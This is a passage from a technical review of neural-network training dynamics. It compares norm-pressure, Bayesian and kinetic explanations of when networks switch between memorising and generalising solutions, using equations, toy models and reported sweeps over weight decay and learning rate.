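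Loshchilov and Hutter also report a Bayesian interpretation of decoupled decay, which they credit to Aitchison. It treats training as estimating a moving target, because the best value of each weight changes as the other weights change. The prior describes one step of this movement and includes a slight pull towards zero. This prior applies again at every step, so accumulating data never outweigh it. The prior therefore can't be the initial preference that fades in the Bayesian explanation of late switches.

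### Normalised layers

Many networks include normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a standard spread. If the weights before it are all halved, the outputs and their spread are halved too, and the rescaled result is the same. A network whose function $f$ never changes when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number $c$ is scale-invariant:

$$f(c\,w) = f(w) \quad\text{for every } c > 0.$$

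Shrinking the weights of such a network always lowers the L2 penalty without changing the loss. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, conclude that the penalised loss has no minimum, so there are no most probable weights. The penalty also cannot rank functions. If a memorising and a generalising solution are both available at a norm of 10, they are also available at a norm of 0.1. Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument therefore does not apply to these networks, because it assumes that larger logits need larger weights.

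In a scale-invariant network, the prior over functions also doesn't depend on $\lambda$. Only the direction of $w$ affects the function, and a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight gives equal probability to every direction, whatever that variance is. Changing the variance therefore doesn't change the Bayesian odds between solutions.

Weight decay still affects training by changing how fast the weight vector turns. Halving the norm doubles the gradient, and a step of the same size turns the shorter vector about twice as far. The direction therefore changes about four times as fast under SGD, but only about twice as fast under Adam, which cancels the change in gradient size. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) defines the effective learning rate as $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ for SGD and $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ for Adam.

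Without decay, gradient steps keep lengthening the weight vector, and the effective learning rate falls. With decay, van Laarhoven calculates that under SGD the norm settles at a value proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (The printed expression is $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but this doesn't follow from the paper's formula for the norm.) Quadrupling $\lambda$ therefore doubles the effective learning rate.

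This effect can account for most of what weight decay does in such networks. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that, with batch normalisation, the schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of how much weight decay improved generalisation. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to a norm of 1 after each step, $\lambda$ had almost no effect on test error, except when $\lambda$ was large.

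Wang and Aitchison prove a related result for AdamW. In a fully scale-invariant network, doubling $\lambda$ while halving the learning rate and the initial weights (and adjusting one small constant in the optimiser) leaves the function unchanged at every step of training, even though the identity implies that doubling $\lambda$ halves the prior variance.

If stronger decay makes a switch happen earlier in a normalised network, the result may support the kinetic explanation as much as norm pressure, because stronger decay also raises the effective learning rate. Real transformers fall between the two cases. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, cancels a change of scale only when the whole weight matrix is rescaled, as van Laarhoven notes. If two circuits share a matrix, decay can still weaken one relative to the other and so change the function. The weights that produce the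 logits usually have no normalisation after them, so the penalty acts on them in the ordinary way.

### Priors that do not come from weight decay

With $\lambda = 0$, the Gaussian prior implied by the penalty has infinite variance and doesn't favor any solution over another. The switches that Carroll et al. and Singh et al. observed without weight decay therefore can't depend on this prior.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence for grokking in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained networks without weight decay on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 113. The networks at first failed to generalise, which the researchers traced to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Once the correct logit is much larger than the others, the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero and the gradient for the correct answer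 vanishes. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks grokked while their weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not, in general, require weight decay or a falling norm.

These results do not count against a prior based on the local learning coefficient or on program length, since neither quantity contains $\lambda$. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) note in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* that a model's inductive bias comes from its structure as well as from the prior on its weights. They also use an earlier result in which the prior enters through the starting weights. For linear models with more weights than data points and no noise in the data, drawing the starting weights from the prior and running gradient descent without a penalty gives exact samples from the posterior.

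In the two-weight model, suppose both starting weights come from a Gaussian with variance 1. Training without decay brings their sum to 2 and leaves their difference with its initial variance of 2. The final weights then have exactly the posterior distribution for this prior, given that the sum is 2. With weak decay, every run ends near $(1, 1)$, the posterior's most probable point. Adding decay in this model therefore makes the outcome less like a sample from the posterior, even though the penalty and the prior have the same form.

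A decay experiment can still test a Bayesian explanation with a prior from the architecture if its supporters say how decay enters. One way is to count the penalty as part of the loss. If $\Delta\kappa$ is the difference in local learning coefficients and $\Delta\lVert w\rVert^2$ the difference in squared norms, both memorising minus generalising, the log odds in favour of memorising are roughly

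$$n\left(\Delta L - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta\lVert w\rVert^2\right) - \Delta\kappa\,\log n.$$

In the earlier free energy example, $\Delta L$ was 0.01 and $\Delta\kappa$ was 40, which made the two solutions equally probable at about 43,000 examples. If the lower-loss solution also has a squared norm larger by 200, then $\lambda = 5\times10^{-5}$ halves its advantage in loss and moves that point to about 91,000 examples. At $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ the advantage is gone and the switch never happens. Comparing penalised losses alone gives the same threshold of $10^{-4}$, so observing it would not favour the Bayesian explanation. The predicted delay at smaller $\lambda$ is more informative, provided the experimenter estimates the norms and coefficients beforehand, uses an L2 penalty with plain gradient descent, and avoids normalised layers.

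## How slow growth looks like a penalty on complexity

Training without an L2 penalty ($\lambda = 0$) can give nearly the same result as training with one. Gradient descent learns some parts of a solution much more slowly than others, and a part it has barely begun to learn is still small, as it would be under a penalty. This makes it hard to tell a bias against complex solutions from a delay in learning them.

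### Early stopping and ridge regression

In linear regression the resemblance is easy to calculate. We can split the inputs into perpendicular directions that gradient descent learns independently. Let $s$ be the strength of a direction, meaning the average squared size of the inputs along it, and let $\theta^*$ be the coefficient that fits the data best in that direction. The loss from using $\theta$ instead is $\tfrac{s}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then gives

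$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = s(\theta^*-\theta), \qquad \theta(t) = \big(1-e^{-st}\big)\,\theta^*,$$

if training starts from zero. Here $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Ridge regression adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ and goes straight to the minimum, which is

$$\theta = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\theta^*.$$

Both methods fit strong directions almost completely and weak ones hardly at all. If $\lambda = 1/t$, the fractions of $\theta^*$ that they reach are also similar:

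| $st$ | Gradient flow | Ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ | Penalty that would match gradient flow exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | $0.95/t$ |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | $0.58/t$ |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | $0.0005/t$ |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that gradient flow at time $t$ fits each direction at least as much as ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ does, and at most 30% more. They used this to bound the risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. For any inputs and true coefficients, the risk of gradient flow at every $t$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$. When each method uses its best setting, the average risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

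The match was closer still in their simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, where the risk of gradient flow was never more than 1.22 times that of ridge. When they instead compared solutions with the same norm, the largest ratio was 1.005. They had no theory to explain why this match was so close.

No single $\lambda$ makes the two methods identical in every direction. But Ali and colleagues also showed that gradient flow at time $t$ exactly solves a problem with a separate penalty for each direction, with $s/(e^{st}-1)$ replacing $\lambda$. The last column of the table comes from this formula. These penalties correspond to a Gaussian prior whose width depends on the training inputs and grows during training, so the prior cannot represent a belief held before seeing the data.

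A penalty that fades in this way behaves more like the prior in the Bayesian explanation than like norm pressure. The norm-pressure explanation requires a constant penalty, which can dominate once the loss is small. A fixed Bayesian prior gives a $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$. Here $\lambda = 1/t$, so training twice as long on the same examples weakens the shrinkage about as much as doubling the number of examples would. This partly answers the objection that more training steps do not mean more data, although only new data can correct errors in $\theta^*$ that come from noise.

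Slow growth looks like a norm penalty because $s$ determines both how fast gradient descent learns a direction and how large a norm the direction needs. To produce outputs of a given size, $\theta$ has to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so its square is proportional to $1/s$. The learning time is also proportional to $1/s$. A direction whose $s$ is 1,000 times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as long to learn and needs 1,000 times the squared norm for the same outputs. In Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature networks, slow components turn the generalising solution into the memorising one, so the memorising solution is slow to learn and also needs a large norm. No such theorem covers networks that learn their own features, where learning time and norm need not rise together.

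### Growth rates and posterior odds

When strategies grow exponentially, their shares also resemble posterior probabilities. For two strategies, the first section showed that the curves are identical. The match holds for any number of strategies and at every step. If strategy $i$ has share $x_i$ and grows by a factor $g_i$ in one step, its new share is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,g_i}{\sum_k x_k\,g_k}.$$

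This is Bayes' theorem, with the old share as the prior and the growth factor as the likelihood of the new data. Biologists call it the replicator equation and use it to describe how fitter types spread through a population. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) credits Harper and Shalizi with independently recognising the match in 2009.

A head start thus corresponds to prior odds, and a difference in growth corresponds to evidence. In the first section's example, the odds became even after about 1,390 examples. A strategy that starts a million times smaller than its rival and grows 1% faster per step takes the same number of steps to catch up. In continuous time, the logarithm of a strategy's share rises at a rate equal to its growth rate minus the average growth rate. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026)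 interprets this difference as the rate at which log-evidence accumulates.

None of this makes training Bayesian. Shalizi showed in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. Iacovacci warns against concluding that any system that follows the equation is Bayesian, because many systems of proportional growth have the same form but do not perform inference.

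Another difference is that the likelihood of the data under a hypothesis does not depend on how probable the hypothesis currently is, whereas a growth rate can depend on all the current shares. Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) therefore treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation. Growth rates in a neural network do depend on the shares, because all the strategies learn from the same remaining error. But if that error multiplies every growth rate by the same factor, it changes how fast the shares move but not the path they follow. Harper uses the same fact to simplify the continuous version of the equation.

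The match with Bayesian updating fails if one strategy can turn into another. Iacovacci points out that Bayes' theorem no longer describes a population once there is mutation. The match may also fail for networks whose strategies share components, like those in *Strategy Coopetition*, because training one strategy can build part of the other. A strategy could then grow from a share of zero, which Bayesian updating rules out because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

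The exponent in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the posterior odds is a change of clock of the harmless kind. Suppose the generalising strategy starts at strength $A$ and the memorising one at $B$, and at step $N$ they grow at the rates $aN^{-\alpha}$ and $bN^{-\alpha}$. Both then slow down together. Adding up the difference gives

$$\log\frac{\text{memorising share}}{\text{generalising share}} = \frac{b-a}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{A}{B}.$$

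Wurgaft and colleagues use $\gamma\,\Delta L$ in place of $(b-a)/(1-\alpha)$ and the complexity term in place of $\log(A/B)$. Both formulas give the ordinary logistic curve when time is measured as $\tau = N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\tau$ increases ten times more slowly at step 10,000 than at step 100.

The kinetic reading also explains the odd step in their derivation, where they sum the remaining excess loss. If each strategy grows in proportion to the remaining error, this sum determines how far the shares have moved. The clock in Nguyen and Reddy's theory, which slows as the network memorises, is also a running total of remaining error.

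Wurgaft and colleagues argue that accounts based on one circuit cannot explain why switches occur in so many tasks. In-context classification often relies on an induction head, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. Their one-layer transformers still switch in the balls and urns task, though they never learn an induction head. This is a fair objection to a theory about induction heads, but not to the kinetic explanation in general, because the formula above requires only two strategies with different growth rates, whatever circuits produce them.

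### Training speed as evidence

Bayesians compare models by their marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the probability a model gives to the whole dataset after averaging over its prior. Lyle and colleagues connect this quantity with training speed by writing its logarithm as a sum of prediction scores:

$$\log P(D_1,\dots,D_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

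Each term scores how well a model that has learned from the earlier examples predicts the next one. A model that needs only a few examples to predict well has few bad scores, so its evidence is high.

Suppose two models predict yes-or-no labels. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for 10 examples and 0.99 from then on, while the second stays at 0.5 for 50 examples before switching to 0.99. After 100 examples they predict equally well, but the evidence for the first is about 700 billion times greater.

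The complexity penalty in singular learning theory has the same origin. The free energy is a negative log marginal likelihood, confined to one region of the weights. Since it is approximately $nL + \kappa\log n$, each new example adds about

$$L + \frac{\kappa}{n}.$$

A solution with a larger learning coefficient $\kappa$ therefore predicts worse for longer, and the penalty $\kappa\log n$ is the total extra loss from those predictions. In the earlier example, with coefficients of 10 and 50, the expected loss on the next example after 1,000 examples is 0.12 for the generalising solution and 0.15 for the memorising one. The memorising solution begins to predict better at 4,000 examples, but the odds are not even until about 43,000, when its later gains have offset its earlier extra loss. A learner that always used whichever solution currently predicted better would switch about ten times sooner.

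This result measures speed in examples rather than training steps. For linear models and infinitely wide networks, Lyle and colleagues show that gradient descent can supply the scores:

1. Draw starting weights from the prior.
2. Train to convergence on the first $i-1$ examples.
3. Record the loss on example $i$, and repeat for the next $i$.

The negative total loss is, on average and up to a constant, a lower bound on the log evidence. The model trains to convergence again each time an example arrives, so the losses do not form an ordinary training curve.

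For ordinary deep networks, Lyle and colleagues only conjecture a similar link and offer preliminary experimental support. They trained several architectures to classify pictures of clothing and used gradient descent to learn how to combine their outputs. Architectures with a lower total training loss tended to have a lower test loss, and those that generalised better received more weight in the combination. Within a single network, the units that predicted the labels best also got larger weights. Gradient descent might therefore favour the strategy with more Bayesian evidence without calculating it.

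However, their proof about combinations covers linear models whose errors are independent. Ridge and dMMSE probably make related errors, since they estimate the task from the same examples. The result also concerns the final weights, so it does not predict when a network will switch.

### One run in three vocabularies

A small model can show how all three explanations describe the same run. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from an experiment. A generalising and a memorising strategy have one weight each, and both reduce the same loss:

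$$L = e^{-\left(a_{\text{gen}}w_{\text{gen}}^2 + a_{\text{mem}}w_{\text{mem}}^2\right)}.$$

Training also includes the L2 penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_{\text{gen}}^2 + w_{\text{mem}}^2)$. Under gradient flow, the squared weights follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log w_{\text{gen}}^2 = 4a_{\text{gen}}L - 2\lambda, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log w_{\text{mem}}^2 = 4a_{\text{mem}}L - 2\lambda.$$

Decay shrinks both weights at the same relative rate, so it cancels out of their ratio $R = w_{\text{mem}}^2/w_{\text{gen}}^2$:

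$$\frac{d}{dt}\log R = 4\,(a_{\text{mem}}-a_{\text{gen}})\,L.$$

The ratio can change only while some loss remains. If the generalising strategy dominates, its weight stops growing when $4a_{\text{gen}}L = 2\lambda$. Decay therefore keeps the loss near $\lambda/(2a_{\text{gen}})$ instead of letting it vanish, and the ratio grows as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log R \approx 2\lambda\left(\frac{a_{\text{mem}}}{a_{\text{gen}}}-1\right).$$

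Now let $a_{\text{gen}} = 1$, $a_{\text{mem}} = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, and let $R$ start at 1/1,000. The logarithm of $R$ grows by about 0.01 per unit of time and has to rise by $\log 1{,}000 = 6.9$, so the squared weights should be equal near $t = 690$.

Solving the full equations from $w_{\text{gen}} = 1.5$ gives almost the same crossover time. The ratio grows faster than estimated at first, when the loss is still high, and more slowly than estimated near the crossover. These two errors nearly cancel. Smaller starting weights with the same ratio give an earlier crossover, because more learning happens before the loss is low. Starting from $w_{\text{gen}} = 0.1$, the crossover comes at about $t = 420$.

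Without decay, the ratio has risen only to about 1/350 after a million units of time. The squared weights would become equal only if $w_{\text{gen}}^2$ grew a millionfold, and the loss vanishes long before that, so the switch effectively never happens.

The three explanations describe the parts of this run as follows:

| In the model | Norm pressure | Bayesian | Kinetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ratio of 1/1,000 | Not explained | Prior odds against memorising | A late start for memorising |
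| $a_{\text{mem}}$ is 1.5 times $a_{\text{gen}}$ | Memorising needs two-thirds of the squared norm for the same loss | Each example favours memorising | The loss drives memorising 1.5 times as fast |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | The pressure that causes the switch | Part of what sets the evidence per unit of time | The reason some error remains to learn from |

These readings fit the same curve but differ on which strategy is simpler. Memorising is simpler by norm, because the total squared norm falls from about 5.3 to 3.8 when the model switches to it. In the Bayesian reading, prior odds of a thousand to one against memorising make it look complex, although in the model it only started with a smaller weight.

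The Bayesian reading also needs a conversion factor between loss and evidence. In balance with decay, the generalising strategy alone has a loss of 0.0050 and the memorising strategy alone has 0.0033. If each unit of time supplied one example, this difference of 0.0017 would put the crossover beyond $t = 4{,}000$. Matching the actual time requires a factor of about 6, which is the role of $\gamma$ in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. The curve is exactly logistic in the loss accumulated over time, but not in $t$ itself, because the loss keeps changing. Measured in accumulated loss, the crossover comes at 3.45 for every value of $\lambda$.

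The norm-pressure and kinetic explanations are harder to separate here because, as with $s$ in linear regression, one number per strategy determines both its growth rate and the norm it needs. Nothing in the equations makes the first strategy the general one, so we can swap the strategies' names, and the same run becomes a case of grokking.

### Wider networks memorise sooner

In Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the effect of wider MLP layers appears mainly as a smaller exponent $\beta$. But they also fitted $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ separately for each width, so the evidence term could change too.

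A kinetic account can explain the same finding by assuming that memorisation grows faster, or starts stronger, in wider layers. A wider layer has more units that may happen to respond to a particular task, so it may need less training to store that task. Park and colleagues interpreted the effect of wider embeddings in their own experiments this way. The norm-pressure explanation instead adjusts the norm of the memorising solution. Spreading the stored facts over more units might allow smaller weights, but this explanation also needs a penalty or some other source of pressure on the norm.

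Either of two changes would halve the two-strategy model's crossover time, from about 690 to 345, according to the approximate formula. One is raising the starting ratio from 1/1,000 to about 1/32, which we could call either a larger head start or a weaker prior. The other is raising $a_{\text{mem}}$ from 1.5 to 2. The loss then drives memorising twice as fast as generalising, and memorising needs only half the squared norm that generalising needs for the same loss.

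A higher starting ratio would shift the curve to an earlier time, while a higher $a_{\text{mem}}$ would shift it earlier and also make it steeper. Careful measurement of the full curve could therefore distinguish a head start from a difference in growth, but not a head start from a prior, or faster growth from stronger evidence.

### More tasks delay the switch

The effect of task diversity constrains the Bayesian model more than the effect of width does, because $\Delta L$ and $K$ are fixed for each number of tasks $M$ before fitting. The free constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only set how strongly the delay depends on $M$. As derived earlier, the crossover time grows as $M^{(\beta+\delta)/(1-\alpha)}$, where $\delta$ describes how quickly the loss advantage shrinks. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the exponent is 1.4, so doubling the number of tasks multiplies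 the crossover time by 2.6.

On the kinetic explanation, more tasks take longer to memorise. Gibson and colleagues found that memorisation slowed as they increased the number of Markov chains, while the generalising circuit took roughly the same time to form. If the speed of memorisation falls as $M^{-\nu}$, then the simplified account of ICL fading, given in the section on the kinetic explanation, implies a delay proportional to $M^{\nu}$. Setting $\nu = 1.4$ would then reproduce the Bayesian example.

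Researchers can measure the exponent $\nu$, however. Nguyen and Reddy's MLPs took a time proportional to $M^{0.7}$ to memorise their lists, which would make the delay grow more slowly than the number of tasks. In the balls and urns task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, so $\nu$ would have to be above 1 there. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are too different. But if researchers infer $\nu$ from the delay itself, the kinetic account only restates the delay and doesn't explain it.

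Norm pressure can also delay the switch if storing more tasks requires a larger norm. In the two-strategy model, a larger norm for the memorising solution means a lower $a_{\text{mem}}$. Reducing $a_{\text{mem}}$ from 1.5 to 1.25 doubles the estimated crossover time to about 1,380, and at 1 the ratio never changes. So a modest rise in the memorising solution's norm can cause a long delay, and a larger rise can prevent the switch. Norm pressure is a less likely explanation for the longest runs by Wurgaft and colleagues, with 256 and 512 urns, because the researchers produced those switches by lowering the learning rate rather than by using weight decay.

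A limit on what the network can store would also stop the switch at high diversity, and Gibson and colleagues explain their upper threshold this way. They point to similar results for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These models generalise early and memorise later, and when they start to memorise depends on the dataset's size. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, they don't overfit even after long training.

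## Predictions about what sets the time of the switch

Explanations that fit the same training curve can still make different predictions about what would have made the switch come earlier or later. In their simplest forms, the three explanations imply different measures of training time. If weight decay drives the switch, the timing depends on the total shrinkage, which is proportional to steps × $\eta$ × $\lambda$. If learning speed drives it, the timing depends on how far the loss gradient has moved the weights, which is proportional to steps × $\eta$. If evidence drives it, the timing depends on the number of examples seen, which is steps × $B$, where $B$ is the batch size (the number of examples per step).

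### Three clocks

Suppose a network trained by plain gradient descent on fresh examples switches at 100,000 steps, and the time it spends fitting the data at the start is negligible. The clocks then predict these switch times:

| Change | Norm pressure | Kinetic | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve $\eta$ | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Halve $\lambda$ | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Double $B$ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

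Changing $\eta$ and $\lambda$ is enough to distinguish the three explanations. Doubling the batch size is still worthwhile, because otherwise the only evidence for the Bayesian explanation of the timing would be that those two changes had no effect.

The Bayesian column assumes that the prior does not come from weight decay. If decay counts as part of the loss, halving $\lambda$ can make a switch to memorising come earlier. In the free energy example, halving $\lambda$ from $5\times10^{-5}$ reduces the number of examples at which the two solutions are equally probable from about 91,000 to about 58,500. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula counts steps at a given batch size, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing $\eta$ or $B$ unless we specify how its constants depend on them.

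Explanations that combine mechanisms can also predict the same timing as norm pressure alone. In the two-strategy model of the last section, a difference in growth rates produces the switch, but decay determines how long it takes, so the crossover time is roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The same holds for the fading of in-context learning (ICL) in the simplified version of Nguyen and Reddy's theory. Timing that matches the norm-pressure column is therefore good evidence that decay drives the switch, but it does not show that differences in learning speed are irrelevant.

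### What blurs the clocks

Most experiments use momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta_1$ of the previous step to each new one. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the slow phase of training exactly for linear models that use the whole dataset at every step. With an L2 penalty and weak decay, the number of steps is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{\eta\lambda}.$$

With decoupled decay, which bypasses the momentum, the factor $1-\beta_1$ disappears. In Musat's two-weight model with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the difference between the weights took 693 steps to halve. Momentum of 0.9 cuts this to about 62 steps with an L2 penalty but leaves it at 693 with decoupled decay. The kinetic timescale shortens in both cases, because momentum always amplifies the loss gradient. Changing $\beta_1$ under decoupled decay could therefore be another test.

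Adam causes a different problem because it divides each step by the typical gradient size. If that size comes mostly from random variation between batches, doubling the batch shrinks the divisor by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the useful part of each step grows by the same factor. The kinetic prediction then drops from 100,000 steps to about 71,000, which an experimenter could mistake for partial support for the Bayesian explanation.

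Random variation between batches can also move the network by itself. Under plain gradient descent, it adds a random movement to each step, with variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. If this noise alone drove the switch, halving $\eta$ would delay it to about 400,000 steps and doubling the batch would delay it to 200,000. Halving $\eta$ and $B$ together keeps the noise constant relative to the gradient's progress, but then all three explanations predict 200,000 steps, so this control can't distinguish them. A better control doubles the batch and adds enough artificial noise to offset the resulting drop in batch noise.

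Learning-rate schedules need care as well, because the kinetic clock then depends on the sum of $\eta$ over all steps so far.

The Bayesian clock is ambiguous when training reuses data, because it could count every example processed, including repeats, or only distinct examples. With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, the network has seen the whole dataset by step 100. If the switch comes at step 100,000, after 1,000 passes through the data, the first count has risen the whole time, while the second stopped at step 100. When every step uses the whole dataset, as in the grokking runs of Nanda and colleagues, doubling the batch requires adding data or repeating examples within a batch. Testing the prediction in the third row of the table therefore requires fresh examples at every step.

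### The norm-contraction formula

The most detailed timing prediction for grokking comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. Let $V$ be the squared weight norm. When the loss gradient is negligible, each step multiplies $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, which is about $1-2\eta\lambda$. If $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the value of $V$ when the network has memorised its training set, and $V_\star$ is the value at which test accuracy jumps, the delay between the two is

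$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

$\kappa$ is a correction for AdamW, not the local learning coefficient. It would be 1 if decay alone changed the norm, but AdamW's gradient steps remain substantial, and the measured value in one-layer transformers was about 0.24. In the main setting, $\eta\lambda$ was 0.001, $V_{\text{mem}}$ was about 11,900 and $V_\star$ was about 2,500. With $\kappa = 0.252$, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

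Truong and colleagues fitted $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ in this one setting and used them to predict the delays in 26 runs with other values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. The delays covered a 41-fold range, and the mean error was 17.7%, about the same as the variation between runs with identical settings. Across 46 runs in which the architecture and modulus also varied, the mean error rose to 23.3%, and for modulus 53 it was 67%.

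These predictions test the factor $1/(\eta\lambda)$ well but the norm ratio only weakly, because $V_\star/V_{\text{mem}}$ hardly varied within one architecture and its logarithm was almost constant. Separate fits for each factor gave exponents of 1.02 for $\eta$ and 1.26 for $\lambda$, where the formula implies 1 for both. The norm ratio explained only 8% of the variation in its fit. A rule that divided a constant by $\eta\lambda$ might have predicted the delays nearly as well, and any explanation in which decay controls the timing would imply such a rule.

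The norm may not be the slowest part of the process. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the size of the logits but usually not which answer has the largest one, so the weight vector also has to change direction. In six runs that grokked, the norm settled about four times faster than the direction.

The value of $\kappa$ also depends on how one measures it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in earlier runs, AdamW made the norm contract 41% faster than decay alone. This seems to contradict the later finding that it contracts about four times more slowly. Part of the conflict comes from the baseline. The earlier paper compares the contraction of the squared norm with $\eta\lambda$, but decay alone shrinks the squared norm at the rate $2\eta\lambda$. Measured against $2\eta\lambda$, the earlier rate corresponds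 to a $\kappa$ of about 0.7. The later fit also makes the contraction look slower because, unlike the earlier one, it does not allow for a level at which the norm stops falling.

### Sweeps over weight decay and learning rate

In earlier runs, Truong and colleagues swept $\lambda$ on addition modulo 97, with $\eta = 0.001$ and ten random seeds per setting. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar sweep for networks that learn modular addition and multiplication together. The third column below follows from the norm-adjusted delays in the earlier paper, and the last column gives the times for addition.

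| $\lambda$ | One task, total steps | One task, steps after memorising | Two tasks, total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | about 12,100 | 97,967 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | about 4,200 | 28,467 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | about 2,100 | 16,267 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | about 990 | 13,333 |

In the one-task runs, a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ reduces the total time only sixfold, but the total includes memorising, which takes longer under strong decay. Counted from the end of memorising, the delay falls about twelvefold, and $\lambda$ times the delay stays between about 990 and 1,260. This is close to what the norm-pressure explanation predicts. With two tasks, $\lambda$ times the total time is also roughly constant for $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5, but the speed-up is smaller between 0.5 and 1.

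The relationship fails when decay is too strong. At $\lambda = 2$, only three of the ten one-task networks grokked, after about 44,000 steps on average, and at $\lambda = 5$ none did. No network grokked at $\lambda = 0.01$ either, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. The pattern in the table implies a delay of about 120,000 steps, so these runs don't rule out grokking at that strength.

Nanda and colleagues state in their appendix that weaker decay slows grokking, but the timings they give there suggest the opposite: about 3,000 epochs for $\lambda = 0.3$, 5,000 to 10,000 for $\lambda = 1$ and 20,000 for $\lambda = 3$. The caption of the accompanying loss plots also says that weaker decay is slower, and both sweeps in the table found the same. The timings for 0.3 and 3 were most likely swapped, so they are not good evidence that stronger decay delays grokking.

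The effect of $\eta$ is less regular. With $\lambda = 1$, Truong and colleagues' networks took 840 steps to grok at $\eta = 0.002$, 1,760 at 0.001, 5,280 at 0.0005, 35,680 at 0.0002 and 100,350 at 0.0001. The first halving roughly doubles the time, as the norm-pressure and kinetic explanations predict, but the full twentyfold reduction makes grokking about 119 times slower. The researchers count the sweep as support for inverse scaling because a straight line against $1/\eta$ has an $R^2$ of 0.92, but that line gives a negative time at $\eta = 0.002$. The steep rise is also hard to reconcile with the exponent of 1.02 that the same group later fitted over the same range of $\eta$.

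Comparing the two sweeps shows that the product $\eta\lambda$ is not enough to predict the time of the switch under AdamW. The product is 0.0001 both for $\eta = 0.001$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ and for $\eta = 0.0001$ with $\lambda = 1$, but the networks took 12,700 steps in the first case and 100,350 in the second. One possible reason is that AdamW's gradient steps and decay balance at a squared norm roughly proportional to $\eta/\lambda$, and this ratio is 100 times larger in the first case.

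Other learning-rate sweeps agree on the general direction but not on the exponent:

- Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that a tenfold change in $\eta$ changed the grokking time sevenfold, while the norm at grokking stayed near 49. In these unconstrained runs, $\eta$ affected how fast the network reached that norm but hardly affected its value. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 3 lowered the value from 63 to 49.
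- *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) varied $\eta$ from 0.00003 to 0.01 over 108 runs, and grokking came sooner at higher rates.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found an exception on Dyck sequences, which are strings of matched brackets. Grokking took 6,200 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ but only 4,900 at 0.001.
- *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs that grokked and found that the time scaled as $\eta^{-0.50}$ and $\lambda^{-0.64}$. In the 100,000-step example, halving $\eta$ would then give about 141,000 steps and halving $\lambda$ about 156,000. Leaving out runs that did not grok may have flattened these exponents, since slow runs are the likeliest to be missing.

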